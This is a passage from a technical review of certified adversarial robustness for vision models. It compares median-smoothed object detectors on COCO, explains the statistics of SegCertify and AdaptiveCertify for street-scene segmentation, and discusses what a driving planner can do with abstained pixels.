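| Label and grid cell | 30.3% / 3.97% | 32.0% / 4.18% | 9.5% / 0.44% |

With location sorting, binning by both label and grid cell more than triples certified average precision. Sorting by location always helps on clean images, but with grid bins alone it lowers the certified score. The denoiser matters most, raising the best certified score almost tenfold. YOLOv3 was not trained on noisy images, and without the denoiser it fails on most of the noisy copies. The 4.2% comes from an off-the-shelf detector, so training it on noisy images might improve the result.

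A more accurate base model did not help. Chiang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, two detectors that first propose regions of the image and then classify them. Both were better than YOLOv3 before smoothing and worse after it:

| Base model | Average precision, base | Average precision, smoothed | Certified average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 48.66% | 31.93% | 4.21% |
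| Mask R-CNN | 51.28% | 30.53% | 1.67% |
| Faster R-CNN | 50.47% | 29.89% | 1.54% |

The YOLOv3 figures differ slightly from those in the ablations, although the settings are the same. The two R-CNN detectors did worse than YOLOv3 mainly on precision. At a single cutoff, their certified recall was 10.9%, close to YOLOv3's 11.4%, but their certified precision was below 18%, compared with 30% for YOLOv3. This implies that many more of their slots hold a box in at least 5% of the noisy copies. Consistency under noise therefore matters more for certification than accuracy on clean images.

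### A loose bound or a weak attack

The certified average precision of 4.2% is a lower bound, and the smoothed detector may be much more robust. To test this, Chiang and colleagues attacked it with Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), which targets the classification stage of a detector. They took 20 gradient steps and estimated each gradient from 5 noisy samples. The attack reduced recall by only 1.1%, whereas the certificates at a cutoff of 0.8 allow recall to fall from 20.9% to 11.4%. They concluded that the bound is probably quite loose.

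The attack may also have been weak. Five samples give a rough estimate of the gradient of a model defined by the median of 2,000. DAG attacks labels and does not directly try to move boxes, and recall does not count any false boxes it might have created. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) shows that testing with a single attack can considerably overestimate a detector's robustness. It compares a standard detector with one whose layers limit how strongly its class scores can react to a change in the image, using six attacks with an l2 norm of 1.0 on street scenes. DAG, with up to 100 steps, did the most damage to the standard detector, lowering its mean average precision from 79.8% to 20.9%. On the more robust detector, DAG lowered the score by 3 percentage points, while another attack lowered it by more than 11.

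The bound is also probably loose. The percentile lemma is applied to each coordinate separately, so each interval allows for an attack that uses the whole allowed perturbation to move that one edge. The worst-case box combines all four extremes, but a real attack has to move all four edges with a single perturbation. Suppose the base model is linear and the four edges are equally sensitive to four unrelated patterns of pixel changes. An attack on all four edges must divide the allowed perturbation among these patterns, so it can move each edge only half as far as an attack on that edge alone. In the 40-pixel example, the edges would then move by about 4 pixels instead of 8, and the worst-case IoU would be 0.64, which passes. Certified precision and recall are even more pessimistic, because they are calculated as if a single perturbation could do the greatest possible damage to every object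 in the image and also create every possible false box.

An experiment with a much simpler attack helps distinguish between the two explanations. In *COMMIT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended median smoothing to detectors that locate vehicles in 3D using a camera, a laser scanner (LiDAR) or both. Their attacker can only rotate the vehicle ahead or change its distance. They divided the range of angles into intervals of 0.1 degrees, drew 1,000 noisy samples for each, and extended the certificate to the angles in between, under an assumption about the images that they checked empirically. Because the attack has only one parameter, they could search it almost exhaustively, in steps of 0.01 degrees.

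The certificates were tested on two properties in 62 simulated scenes: the detector's confidence in the vehicle stays above 0.8, and its box keeps an IoU above 0.5 with the true one. For CLOCs, a detector that combines camera and LiDAR, and rotations of up to 30 degrees, confidence stayed above 0.8 under attack in 50% of scenes, and the certificates guaranteed this in the same 50%. The box stayed above its IoU threshold under attack in 98% of scenes, but the certificates guaranteed this in only 53%. For a camera-only detector and rotations of up to 10 degrees, the box met the threshold in 82% of scenes, but the certificates covered none. The box certificates were tighter for a LiDAR-only detector, covering every scene for rotations of up to 20 degrees.

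A weak attack can hardly explain these gaps, because the search left out very few angles. Confidence is a single number, while the box certificate combines intervals for seven numbers, which suggests that much of the looseness comes from combining them. Huang and colleagues use a different formula for the worst-case overlap, so the size of their gap does not carry over to COCO. Still, their results support the view that the 4.2% is far too pessimistic. The true robustness of the smoothed YOLOv3 remains unknown, because the 1.1% loss comes from a single attack with few samples.

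### Successors since 2020

No smoothed detector published between 2021 and October 2026 appears to improve on these COCO results. No detector based on a transformer, the architecture behind many recent detectors, appears to have been certified either, although median smoothing would apply to one without modification. These findings are least certain for detectors that use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, as the denoiser. In their review of certified detection, Lébé and colleagues name median smoothing as the only smoothing method and describe certified defences for detectors as still at an early stage. Huang and colleagues provide the closest extension, but their certified scores are not comparable with the COCO figures because they certify one vehicle that is known to be present, which avoids the problem of matching boxes.

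*Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) used median smoothing as a baseline on 50 COCO images, applying it to YOLO11x, a much newer detector than YOLOv3. The noise levels were about 0.0013 and 0.0026, roughly 200 and 100 times lower than in the original experiment. Such low noise allows only tiny radii, because by the paper's calculation, certifying a radius six times the noise level would take about 3.9 billion samples. The lower bounds on IoU differed by 0.44 to 0.59 on average from the IoU that a gradient attack reached. The paper gives no certified average precision, so the comparison does not show whether a modern base model would raise the 4.2%.

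Other researchers have certified detectors on COCO against an attacker who hides an object by controlling one patch of the image. *DetectorGuard* (2021) criticizes median smoothing for lowering average precision on clean COCO images by more than 10 percentage points, compared with less than 1 for its own defence. *ObjectSeeker* (2022) masks parts of the image instead of adding noise. Its stronger version, built on a detector called YOLOR, scored 69.2% on clean images with the defence in place and certified 37.8% of objects at an IoU of 0.5 against patches far from the object. Neither guarantee covers faint changes spread over the whole image, so these figures do not replace the 4.2%. The clean score of 69.2% does show how far detectors have advanced since YOLOv3, but given how the two R-CNN models performed, it is uncertain whether that progress would carry over to a smoothed detector.

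## Certifying street scenes pixel by pixel: SegCertify

A segmentation network avoids the matching problem that weakened the smoothed detector, because it always labels the same pixel positions. The difficulty is that each pixel needs its own vote, and a full-size Cityscapes image has 2,097,152 pixels. Fischer and colleagues solved this with SegCertify, which *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) describes as the first use of randomized smoothing for segmentation. SegCertify gives no label to unstable pixels and certifies all the others together at a single radius.

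### Two direct approaches that fail

There are two obvious ways to reuse the classification procedure. The first, which Fischer and colleagues call JointClass, treats the whole label map as one class, so two noisy copies count as the same class only if their maps agree on every pixel. This needs just one statistical test, but the winning map has to appear in more than half of the copies. If pixels changed their labels independently, each could change in only about one copy in three million for the map to meet that requirement. Real errors cluster, which loosens this limit somewhat, but a street scene has thousands of pixels along the outlines of objects, and some of them change in nearly every copy.

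The other approach, IndivClass, certifies each pixel separately and gives the image the smallest of the pixels' radii. With σ = 0.25, a pixel that gets the same class in 99% of the noisy copies has a radius of 0.58, and one that gets the same class in 51% has a radius of 0.006. An image that contains both has a radius of at most 0.006. If any pixel lacks a provable majority class, the image gets no certificate.

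Sampling makes IndivClass worse. With a total failure probability of 0.001 divided among all the pixels, IndivClass needs more than 90,000 samples to have an even chance of showing that a 51% majority is real. In their conference slides, Fischer and colleagues call the two obstacles "bad components", meaning unstable pixels, and "multiple testing". SegCertify addresses the first with a threshold and the second with a standard statistical correction.

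### The threshold model

Let f_i(x) be the base model's label for pixel i of image x. The user chooses a threshold τ of at least 0.5, and the smoothed model labels each pixel by the rule

g_i(x) = c, if P(f_i(x + ε) = c) > τ for some class c; otherwise it abstains.

*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) notes that this rule defines smoothing more conservatively than an ordinary vote, in which a class only has to get the most votes.

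The theorem follows from the classification formula. A pixel whose top class has a probability above τ has a certified radius of at least

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ).

All labelled pixels share this radius, and the guarantee covers all of them under the same image change. A threshold of 0.75 gives R = 0.67σ and a threshold of 0.95 gives R = 1.64σ. As in median smoothing, the user sets the radius before looking at the image, and the image determines only which pixels get a label. A sky pixel that the model labels correctly in every noisy copy gets the same radius as a pixel that barely passes the threshold.

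Fischer and colleagues state the theorem in a stronger form, that g_i(x + δ) = g_i(x) for every labelled pixel and every δ with a norm below R. However, the proof only shows that the class keeps more than half of the votes on the attacked image, and the model requires more than τ to label a pixel. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies the same theorem to maps of the pixels that influenced a network's decision.

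Suppose τ is 0.75 and a pixel's top class wins 80% of the copies. An attack at the certified radius could lower that share to 57%. The class still has a majority, so no other class can win, but its share is below the threshold and the model abstains. An attacker within the radius can therefore erase some labels but cannot replace them with others. To rule out erasure as well, the top class would need a share of at least 91% on the original image.

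Only the formula for R depends on the noise being Gaussian. With other noise distributions, the same threshold and tests give certificates for other norms, or for transformations such as rotation, where the noise is a random angle. Fischer and colleagues demonstrated this on point clouds (sets of points in 3D space) by labelling the parts of 100 scanned or modelled objects. Under random rotations, the smoothed network labelled 69% of points correctly and abstained on 16%, compared with 91% correct for the undefended network.

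### The algorithm

SegCertify estimates the threshold model from samples in six steps:

1. Draw a small set of noisy copies, run the base model on each, and record the most frequent class at every pixel as a guess.
2. Draw a fresh set of n noisy copies and count, for every pixel, how many give the guessed class.
3. For every pixel, run a binomial test of the hypothesis that the guessed class has a probability of at most τ. The result is a p-value.
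4. Pass all the p-values to a correction for multiple testing, which decides at which pixels the evidence against the hypothesis is strong enough.
5. Keep the guessed class at those pixels and mark the others as abstentions.
6. Return the label map and the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(τ).

All pixels share the same noisy copies, so step 2 needs only n forward passes per image. As in classification, a wrong guess in step 1 leaves a pixel without a label but does not weaken the guarantee.

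The p-value in step 3 is the probability of a count at least as high as the observed one if the true share were exactly τ. For a count of k out of n samples, it is

p-value = P(Binomial(n, τ) ≥ k).

For example, if 90 of 100 samples agree and τ is 0.75, the p-value is about 0.00014. This would be strong evidence that a single pixel's true share exceeds 75%, but it is weak when testing two million pixels. If all of them had a true share of exactly 75%, about 290 would be expected to reach 90 or more agreeing samples by chance.

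### Correcting for two million tests

A certificate is false if the true probability of the pixel's guessed class does not exceed the threshold. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false certificate in the image. The simplest way to keep this rate at most α is the Bonferroni correction, which certifies a pixel only if its p-value is at most α/N, where N is the number of pixels. Each pixel then has at most an α/N chance of being falsely certified, and the chance of at least one false certificate is no more than the sum of these chances, which is at most α.

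For a full-size Cityscapes image and α = 0.001, the cutoff is 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. The smallest possible p-value occurs when all n samples agree, and equals τⁿ. No pixel can get a certificate unless

τⁿ ≤ α/N.

At τ = 0.75, this takes at least 75 samples, and at τ = 0.95, it takes at least 419.

With 100 samples and τ = 0.75, a pixel on which 98 samples agree has a p-value of 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ and passes. With 97, the p-value is 2.1 × 10⁻⁹, which is too high. The 75% threshold therefore works in practice like a threshold of about 97%. A pixel with a true share of 99% passes 92% of the time, one with 97% passes 42% of the time, and one with 90% almost never passes, although its true radius is larger than the certificate requires. With 1,000 samples, the required share falls to about 83%, which reduces abstention while the radius stays the same.

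The Holm correction is less strict and gives the same guarantee. Lehmann and Romano (2005), in *Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate*, describe it as a stepwise procedure that sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them in turn with α/N, α/(N − 1), α/(N − 2), and so on. It stops at the first p-value that exceeds its cutoff and certifies every pixel before it.

The cutoffs can rise because each certified pixel leaves fewer pixels that could be certified by mistake. Suppose m pixels are below the threshold and should not get a certificate. The first of them in the sorted list has at most N − m pixels ahead of it, so its cutoff is at most α/m. The procedure can make a mistake only if at least one of these m pixels has a p-value at or below α/m, and the probability of that is at most m × α/m = α.

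With the Holm correction, a pixel in the full-size image can pass with 97 agreeing samples out of 100 once about 77% of the pixels have passed with 98 or more. It can pass with 96 once about 97% have passed. A typical street scene, with its large areas of road, buildings and sky, can meet the first condition but will rarely meet the second.

A user who can tolerate a few false certificates can relax the cutoff further. Lehmann and Romano replace the family-wise error rate with the k-family-wise error rate, the probability of k or more false certificates. Testing each pixel at kα/N keeps this probability at most α, because the expected number of false certificates is then at most kα and Markov's inequality gives the bound. In a stepwise version, the cutoff stays at kα/N for the first k pixels and then rises to kα/(N + k − i) for the i-th.

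The table shows how many of 100 samples must agree at τ = 0.75 on the full-size image. In each row, the stated limit on false certificates holds with at least 99.9% probability.

| False certificates allowed | Correction | Cutoff for the p-value | Agreeing samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Bonferroni | 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 98 |
| None | Holm, after 77% of pixels have passed | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 97 |
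| Up to 4 | Single cutoff, k = 5 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 97 |
| Up to 2,097 (0.1% of pixels) | Single cutoff, k = 2,098 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 94 |

Allowing four mistakes changes little, and allowing 2,097 reduces the number of samples required by only four. The looser guarantee is also harder to use in a vehicle, because the false certificates can be anywhere in the image and a distant pedestrian can cover fewer than 2,097 pixels.

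None of these corrections requires the tests to be independent, which matters because neighbouring pixels share the same noisy copies and usually change labels together. A correction that exploited this dependence might need fewer samples, but Lehmann and Romano prove that raising any of the stepwise procedure's cutoffs from the k-th onwards would break the guarantee for some pattern of dependence. The guarantee covers only one image, so the chance of a false certificate adds up over the frames of a drive.

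### The cliff at high thresholds

A user who wants a larger radius can raise τ and accept more abstention, but the minimum-sample condition limits how far τ can go. For a given n, the largest usable threshold is (α/N)^(1/n), which is 0.931 with 300 samples on the full-size image. Raising τ from just below this value to just above it changes the image from mostly certified to entirely abstained, because even pixels on which all 300 samples agree no longer get a certificate. The Holm correction cannot help, because its first cutoff is the same as Bonferroni's and it stops at once if no pixel passes.

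Fischer and colleagues varied the threshold with 300 samples and found a sudden drop of this kind just past τ = 0.92. Like the ceiling on a classifier's radius, the drop comes from the sample count, not from instability in the base model.

The limit on τ also limits the radius. The next table compares the maximum radius with that of a classifier, which has only one label to certify, at the same α and σ = 0.25.

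| Samples n | Largest usable τ, full-size image | Largest radius, full-size image | Largest radius, one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.807 | 0.22 | 0.375 |
| 300 | 0.931 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.979 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.998 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

Certifying two million labels instead of one reduces the radius only slightly, and the reduction shrinks as the number of samples grows, because the number of samples needed for a given τ depends on the logarithm of N. An image with four times as many pixels needs only 5 more samples at τ = 0.75 and about 27 more at τ = 0.95.

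The published experiments used sample counts not far above the minimum. At τ = 0.95, the usual choice is 500 samples, and at least 499 of them must agree under the Bonferroni correction.

### Simulated pixels

A small worked case shows how the approaches compare. Take an image of 100 pixels, of which 99 get the right label in 95% of noisy copies, independently of each other. The last pixel lies on a border and gets its top class in only 55%. With 100 samples, α = 0.001 and τ = 0.75:

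- JointClass abstains, because the complete map appears in fewer than 1% of the copies.
- IndivClass almost always abstains too, because 100 samples cannot establish the last pixel's narrow majority at the required confidence.
- SegCertify with the Bonferroni correction abstains on the last pixel and certifies about 86 of the other 99.
- SegCertify with the Holm correction certifies about 98 of them.

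Holm gains more here than on the full-size image because there are few pixels and most pass early, so the cutoffs rise quickly.

Fischer and colleagues ran similar simulations, in which they chose the pixels' error rates under noise. In one, they varied the error rate from 0 to 10% and compared the two direct approaches with both versions of SegCertify. SegCertify kept certifying pixels at error rates where the direct approaches could no longer certify the image.

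The other simulation varied the number of pixels from 100 to a million and allowed either a fixed number of false certificates (0, 1, 2 or 4) or a percentage of the pixels (0.1% or 1%). With none allowed, larger images lose certificates because the cutoff α/N shrinks. A fixed allowance such as 4 only delays this. An allowance that grows with the image keeps the cutoff almost constant, so the share of pixels certified holds steady. The simulations test only the statistics, whereas a real network also has to recognize objects through the noise.

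### Results on Cityscapes

For the main experiment, Fischer and colleagues used HrNetV2, a segmentation network that keeps a high-resolution version of the image throughout its layers. They trained the base model on noisy images and certified 100 street scenes, using 100 samples per scene and τ = 0.75. In the half-scale rows, the network processes the image at half its width and height.

| Scale and model | Noise level σ | Certified radius | Pixel accuracy | Mean IoU | Abstention |
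|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, undefended network | none | none | 97% | 81% | none |
| Full, SegCertify | 0.25 | 0.17 | 88% | 59% | 11% |
| Half, undefended network | none | none | 96% | 76% | none |
| Half, base model without smoothing | none | none | 89% | 51% | none |
| Half, SegCertify | 0.50 | 0.34 | 86% | 54% | 10% |

The accuracy figures are the share of all pixels that SegCertify certifies with the right class, so an abstention counts the same as a wrong label. At full scale, SegCertify labels 89% of all pixels and gets 88% of all pixels right, which means about 99% of its labels are correct. The undefended network's accuracy is lower, at 97%, but it also has to label the difficult pixels that SegCertify leaves out. Missing labels and wrong labels matter differently to a vehicle, and SegCertify leaves 11% of the image unlabeled but certifies a wrong label for only about 1%.

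Mean IoU falls from 81% to 59%, a much larger drop than in accuracy, so scores for the rarer classes must have fallen far more than those for road, buildings and sky. A certified accuracy of 88% is a poor measure of how well the method protects traffic signs or cyclists.

Most of the drop in mean IoU happens before certification. At half scale, the noise-trained base model has a mean IoU of 51%, 25 percentage points below the undefended network. SegCertify then raises it slightly, to 54%. Abstaining can raise mean IoU because a wrongly labelled pixel counts against both its true class and the class it was given, and withholding the label removes the second penalty. A base model that is more accurate under noise would therefore help more than a better statistical test.

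The radius of 0.17 is also very small for an image of this size. A change that large, spread evenly over the image, moves each pixel value by about a sixtieth of one step on the 0–255 scale. The certificate gives no protection against a sticker or a patch of glare that covers many pixels.

### More noise or a higher threshold

The radius is σΦ⁻¹(τ), so raising either σ or τ increases it. In *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) re-evaluated SegCertify on 200 images from each of several datasets, including Cityscapes and Pascal Context, a collection of everyday photographs on which Fischer and colleagues had also tested it. Their base model was HrNetV2, trained with noise at σ = 0.25. Each cell gives certified accuracy followed by abstention.

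| Samples and threshold | σ | Radius | Cityscapes | Pascal Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 100, τ = 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 89% / 7% | 57% / 20% |
| | 0.33 | 0.22 | 81% / 14% | 46% / 31% |
| | 0.50 | 0.34 | 41% / 26% | 15% / 41% |
| n = 500, τ = 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 86% / 12% | 53% / 30% |
| | 0.33 | 0.54 | 76% / 22% | 40% / 46% |
| | 0.50 | 0.82 | 36% / 39% | 12% / 59% |

(For σ = 0.33 and τ = 0.95, the published table gives a radius of 0.52, slightly less than the formula.)

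On Cityscapes, raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.95 at σ = 0.25 more than doubles the radius and lowers accuracy by 3 percentage points. Doubling the noise instead gives a smaller increase in radius and lowers accuracy by 48 points. For this base model, raising the threshold is clearly better, although it takes five times as many samples. Most pixels in a street scene are evidently stable enough under moderate noise to pass even the 0.95 threshold.

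The collapse at σ = 0.50 comes from wrong labels as well as abstentions. SegCertify certifies the correct label for 41% of the Cityscapes pixels, abstains on 26%, and certifies a wrong label for the remaining third or so. The network was trained for half this much noise, and it now predicts the same wrong class for those pixels in nearly every noisy copy of the image. SegCertify correctly certifies these predictions as stable, so a low abstention rate is not evidence that the labels are right.

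Processing the image at half scale prevents most of this damage. Fischer and colleagues still reached 86% accuracy at σ = 0.50, with 10% abstention, probably because shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels. If the noise is added before shrinking, averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise's standard deviation to 0.25, while large objects remain easy to recognize. The shrinking step then counts as part of the base model, so the certificate still applies to changes in the full-size image. However, shrinking also removes detail, so even without any defence, mean IoU is 5 percentage points lower at half scale than at full scale. The loss is probably largest for small, distant objects.

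Pascal Context is harder throughout. Without certification, the base model labels only 58% of the pixels correctly, so SegCertify's certified accuracy of 57% at the smallest radius is close to the best possible with that model. But SegCertify abstains on 20% of the pixels, so it certifies a wrong label for about 23%, compared with about 4% on Cityscapes. The difference comes from the base model, since the theorem, the tests and the sample counts are the same.

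### Where SegCertify abstains

In street scenes, SegCertify abstains more often near the boundaries between labelled regions than elsewhere. Anani and colleagues measured the difference on 100 Cityscapes images, at a noise level where SegCertify abstained on 7.3% of all pixels. It abstained on 19.3% of the pixels near boundaries and 5.1% of the others. Certified accuracy was 71% near boundaries and 92% elsewhere.

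A thin uncertified outline leaves most of a wide road or the side of a nearby lorry certified, but it can take up much of a pole or a distant pedestrian, because these consist largely of boundary pixels. Such objects cover so little of the image that their uncertified pixels barely affect the overall abstention rate.

At many of the pixels where SegCertify abstains, the base model's predictions vary between related classes, such as "rider" and "person" or "car" and "truck". SegCertify also abstains when they vary between unrelated classes, such as "person" and "road". Anani and colleagues use the relations between classes to certify a coarser label, such as "human" or "vehicle", where the exact class is too unstable.

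## Replacing abstention with coarser labels: AdaptiveCertify

Anani and colleagues built AdaptiveCertify on SegCertify. When a pixel's label is too unstable to certify, AdaptiveCertify gives the pixel a broader label, such as "vehicle" instead of "car", if the broader label is stable enough. It keeps SegCertify's threshold, hypothesis tests and radius. How much this helps depends on which pixels SegCertify leaves unlabeled and on what a driving system can do with a broad label.

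### Rare classes and bad weather

Besides abstaining more often near boundaries, SegCertify abstains more on some classes than on others. On Cityscapes, at σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, it abstains on 7% of all pixels, but the average of the per-class abstention rates is 21%. Classes that cover few pixels therefore lose a much larger share of their labels.

Bad weather makes abstention more common everywhere. Anani and colleagues ran the Cityscapes-trained network, without retraining, on ACDC, a collection of street scenes in snow, rain, fog and darkness. SegCertify abstained on about 21% of the pixels, or 37% with every class counted equally. The rate was 35% near boundaries and 20% elsewhere. The latter is about four times the 5.1% on Cityscapes, so abstention in these scenes no longer occurs mostly along boundaries.

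Anani and colleagues also recorded which classes alternate at the abstained pixels in 40 images per dataset. Two of the most frequent combinations on Cityscapes were "building" with "vegetation" and "building" with "person". Of these two, only the second matters for driving, because it could cause the system to miss a pedestrian.

### How the algorithm picks a level

The user supplies a hierarchy of classes. Level 0 holds the 19 Cityscapes classes, and each higher level merges some of them. "Bus" becomes "vehicle" at level 1 and "dynamic obstacle" at level 2. "Person" and "rider" merge into "human". The broad group "obstacle" includes both buildings and people. "Road" belongs to no broader group, so it stays "road" at every level.

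AdaptiveCertify then works in five steps:

1. Run the base model on a small first batch of noisy copies (10 in the experiments that set the thresholds) and average its class scores at every pixel.
2. Take the highest-scoring class as the guess, and compute the gap between its average score and the runner-up's.
3. Use the gap to choose the pixel's level. A large gap keeps the exact class, and a small one moves the pixel to a broader group.
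4. Draw a second, larger batch of n noisy copies. At every pixel, count how many copies give a class within the guessed group.
5. Apply SegCertify's test, with the Bonferroni correction, to that count. Certify the group if it passes, and otherwise abstain.

For Cityscapes, the paper lists the gap thresholds as 0, 0 and 0.25, which fits its definition only if the list starts with the coarsest level. If so, a pixel keeps its exact class when the gap exceeds 0.25 and otherwise gets a label one level coarser. The method then almost never uses the labels "dynamic obstacle" and "obstacle".

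### One pixel between car and truck

Suppose a model labels a pixel on the side of a van "car" in 60% of noisy copies, "truck" in 39.5% and "building" in 0.5%. With 100 samples and τ = 0.75 on a full-size image, a label needs 98 votes to be certified. SegCertify guesses "car", counts about 60 votes and abstains.

AdaptiveCertify's first batch might give average scores of 0.55 for "car" and 0.40 for "truck". The gap is 0.15, so the pixel gets the coarser label "vehicle". If the second batch then has 61 votes for "car", 38 for "truck" and 1 for "building", "vehicle" gets 99 votes and passes. With these probabilities, it would pass about 98.6% of the time. The certified radius is 0.17, the same as for an exact label.

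An attack within that radius could still change the level that the first batch selects. The pixel might then be labeled "truck" or get no label. Apart from sampling errors, it cannot get a label that excludes vehicles, because "vehicle" keeps more than half of the votes.

A broader group gets all the votes of the exact class and possibly more, so with the same samples, AdaptiveCertify never abstains where SegCertify would certify. But the gap rule misses many pixels that could be certified with a broader label. If "car" has 80% of the votes and "truck" 20%, the gap is probably well above 0.25, so the pixel stays at its exact class. "Car" then gets far fewer than the 98 votes needed, although "vehicle" would get all 100.

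### Why the two batches must be separate

As in classification, a label must be selected and tested on separate samples. AdaptiveCertify therefore uses the first batch to choose both the class and the level before testing that choice on the second. If it instead searched the 100 test votes for any grouping that reached 98, every pixel would have several chances to pass by luck.

In a strict hierarchy, however, the level could safely be chosen after the second batch is counted. The first batch would settle only the guessed class. The second would supply a count for that class and for each group that contains it, and the procedure would certify the narrowest label with at least 98 votes. A broader group always has at least as many votes as a narrower one inside it, so a false certificate would require at least 98 votes for the broadest group whose true share is at or below τ. The chance of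 that is already within the limit for one test, so this rule needs no further correction. It would certify the 80% pixel as "vehicle". Anani and colleagues compared only methods that fix the level in advance.

### Certified information gain

Certified accuracy is a poor measure for labels of different breadth, because a method could reach 100% by certifying every pixel as "everything". Anani and colleagues instead use certified information gain (CIG), which gives less credit to broader labels. On Cityscapes, a correctly certified pixel scores

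1 − log(G) / log(19),

where G is the number of exact classes that its label covers. Wrong labels and abstentions score 0, and CIG is the average over all pixels. An exact label has G = 1 and scores 1, so for SegCertify, CIG equals certified accuracy.

"Human" covers two classes and scores 1 − log(2)/log(19), or 0.76. Picking one of 19 classes takes 4.25 bits, and "human" leaves one bit undetermined. If "vehicle" covers all six vehicle classes among the 19, it scores 0.39. A label that covered 15 classes would score only 0.08, even if those were exactly the classes a car must not hit.

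### Fewer abstentions, little more information

Each cell in the table gives CIG followed by abstention, measured on 200 images per dataset.

| Samples and threshold | σ | Cityscapes, SegCertify | Cityscapes, AdaptiveCertify | ACDC, SegCertify | ACDC, AdaptiveCertify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 100, τ = 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.89 / 7% | 0.90 / 5% | 0.67 / 21% | 0.68 / 16% |
| | 0.33 | 0.81 / 14% | 0.83 / 10% | 0.57 / 27% | 0.59 / 22% |
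| | 0.50 | 0.41 / 26% | 0.44 / 15% | 0.25 / 26% | 0.27 / 18% |
| n = 500, τ = 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.86 / 12% | 0.87 / 9% | 0.63 / 29% | 0.64 / 25% |
| | 0.33 | 0.76 / 22% | 0.77 / 18% | 0.51 / 39% | 0.53 / 34% |
| | 0.50 | 0.36 / 39% | 0.40 / 28% | 0.22 / 39% | 0.24 / 31% |

Abstention falls in every row, but CIG rises by at most 0.04, so the abstention rate is a poor measure of how much more information a vehicle gets. The contrast is sharpest on Cityscapes at σ = 0.50 with 100 samples, where abstention drops from 26% to 15% and CIG rises only from 0.41 to 0.44. On average, each newly labelled pixel adds about a quarter as much to CIG as a correct exact label would. Either the new labels are broad or many are wrong, and the published averages do not separate the two. Wrong labels probably explain part of the small gain, since SegCertify already certifies a wrong class for about a third of the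 pixels at this noise level.

At σ = 0.25, AdaptiveCertify reduces abstention slightly over the whole image and more for rare classes. With every class counted equally, abstention falls from 21% to 16% on Cityscapes and from 37% to 29% on ACDC. Near boundaries, it falls from 19.3% to 13.7% on Cityscapes and from 35% to 25% on ACDC, so a quarter of the boundary pixels in bad weather still have no label. AdaptiveCertify helps most on COCO-Stuff, which has 171 classes, where abstention falls from 20% to 13%.

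Anani and colleagues chose the gap thresholds by trying more than 60 settings on the first 100 test images of each dataset, which are also part of the evaluation. The certificates remain valid because the thresholds only decide which label to test, but the small gains in CIG may be slightly overstated.

### What a planner can do with an unlabelled pixel

A planner, the part of a driving system that chooses the path and speed, has to treat an abstained pixel as unknown. If it assumed the pixel was free road, an attacker within the certified radius could make a pedestrian disappear from its map by erasing labels. Treating every unlabelled pixel as blocked removes this danger, but then an attacker, or ordinary fog, could make the vehicle brake unnecessarily.

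Planning research handles uncertain regions in several ways, mostly using estimated uncertainty instead of certificates. The driving planner in *SUPER-AD* (2025) blocks entry into regions where the segmentation is highly uncertain. For robots on rough terrain, *DeepSemanticHPPC* (2020) describes a less restrictive method that groups unclear points into regions and computes alternative paths through different regions. *Planning Paths through Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2022) uses an image-completion network to fill in hidden areas and plans on the result. Applying this last approach to abstained pixels would lose the guarantee, because the filled-in content has no certificate.

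A coarse label is often enough to decide where not to drive. *DeepSemanticHPPC* gives the example of a network that cannot distinguish gravel from grass, both safe for its robot, but confidently rules out water and snow. In *Risk-Aware Planning and Assignment for Ground Vehicles* (2020), pixels of people and cars can both carry an infinite travel cost, so merging the two labels would not change the planned route. The label "obstacle" is also enough to trigger emergency braking when the object is in the vehicle's path.

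Predicting what an obstacle will do next takes a more detailed label. "Human", for example, merges pedestrians with riders, who usually move much faster. *RA-Nav* (2026), a navigation system for flying robots, uses a separate risk model for moving obstacles that depends on their velocity. The label "dynamic obstacle" would be enough to select that model, but "obstacle" would not. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2025) computes robot paths that keep a different distance from each class. If a label covers several classes, such a planner would have to keep the largest of their distances, which is safe but may rule out narrow passages.

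A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows why unstable classes matter. In March 2018, an automated Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman crossing a road (NTSB, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). According to Fortune (2019), US transport accident investigators found that the system had changed its classification of her several times and had failed to predict that her path would cross the vehicle's lane. A stable label such as "dynamic obstacle" might have served better than changing exact ones, but AdaptiveCertify would not guarantee a consistent label from frame to frame because it certifies one image at a time.

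The best hierarchy for a planner may also differ from one based on meaning. Anani and colleagues argue that a vehicle gains more from knowing whether pixels are drivable than from an abstention. But their Cityscapes hierarchy doesn't place "road" in any broader group, so a pixel whose prediction alternates between "road" and "sidewalk" can still get no label. *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020) merges those two classes into one drivable area, because unusual road surfaces can be classified as either. That works for finding debris on the road, but a planner with only the merged label could not tell where the sidewalk begins.

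AdaptiveCertify accepts any hierarchy, so users could group classes by how the vehicle should respond to them, but they would also need a different measure for choosing the thresholds. CIG gives very little weight to the broad labels that matter for braking, and thresholds chosen to maximize it leave those labels almost unused on Cityscapes. Fixing every pixel at one of the broader levels could be the better choice for an emergency-braking system. When Anani and colleagues did this, they certified more pixels than AdaptiveCertify did, but their CIG was lower.

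### The same rule for explanations and circuits

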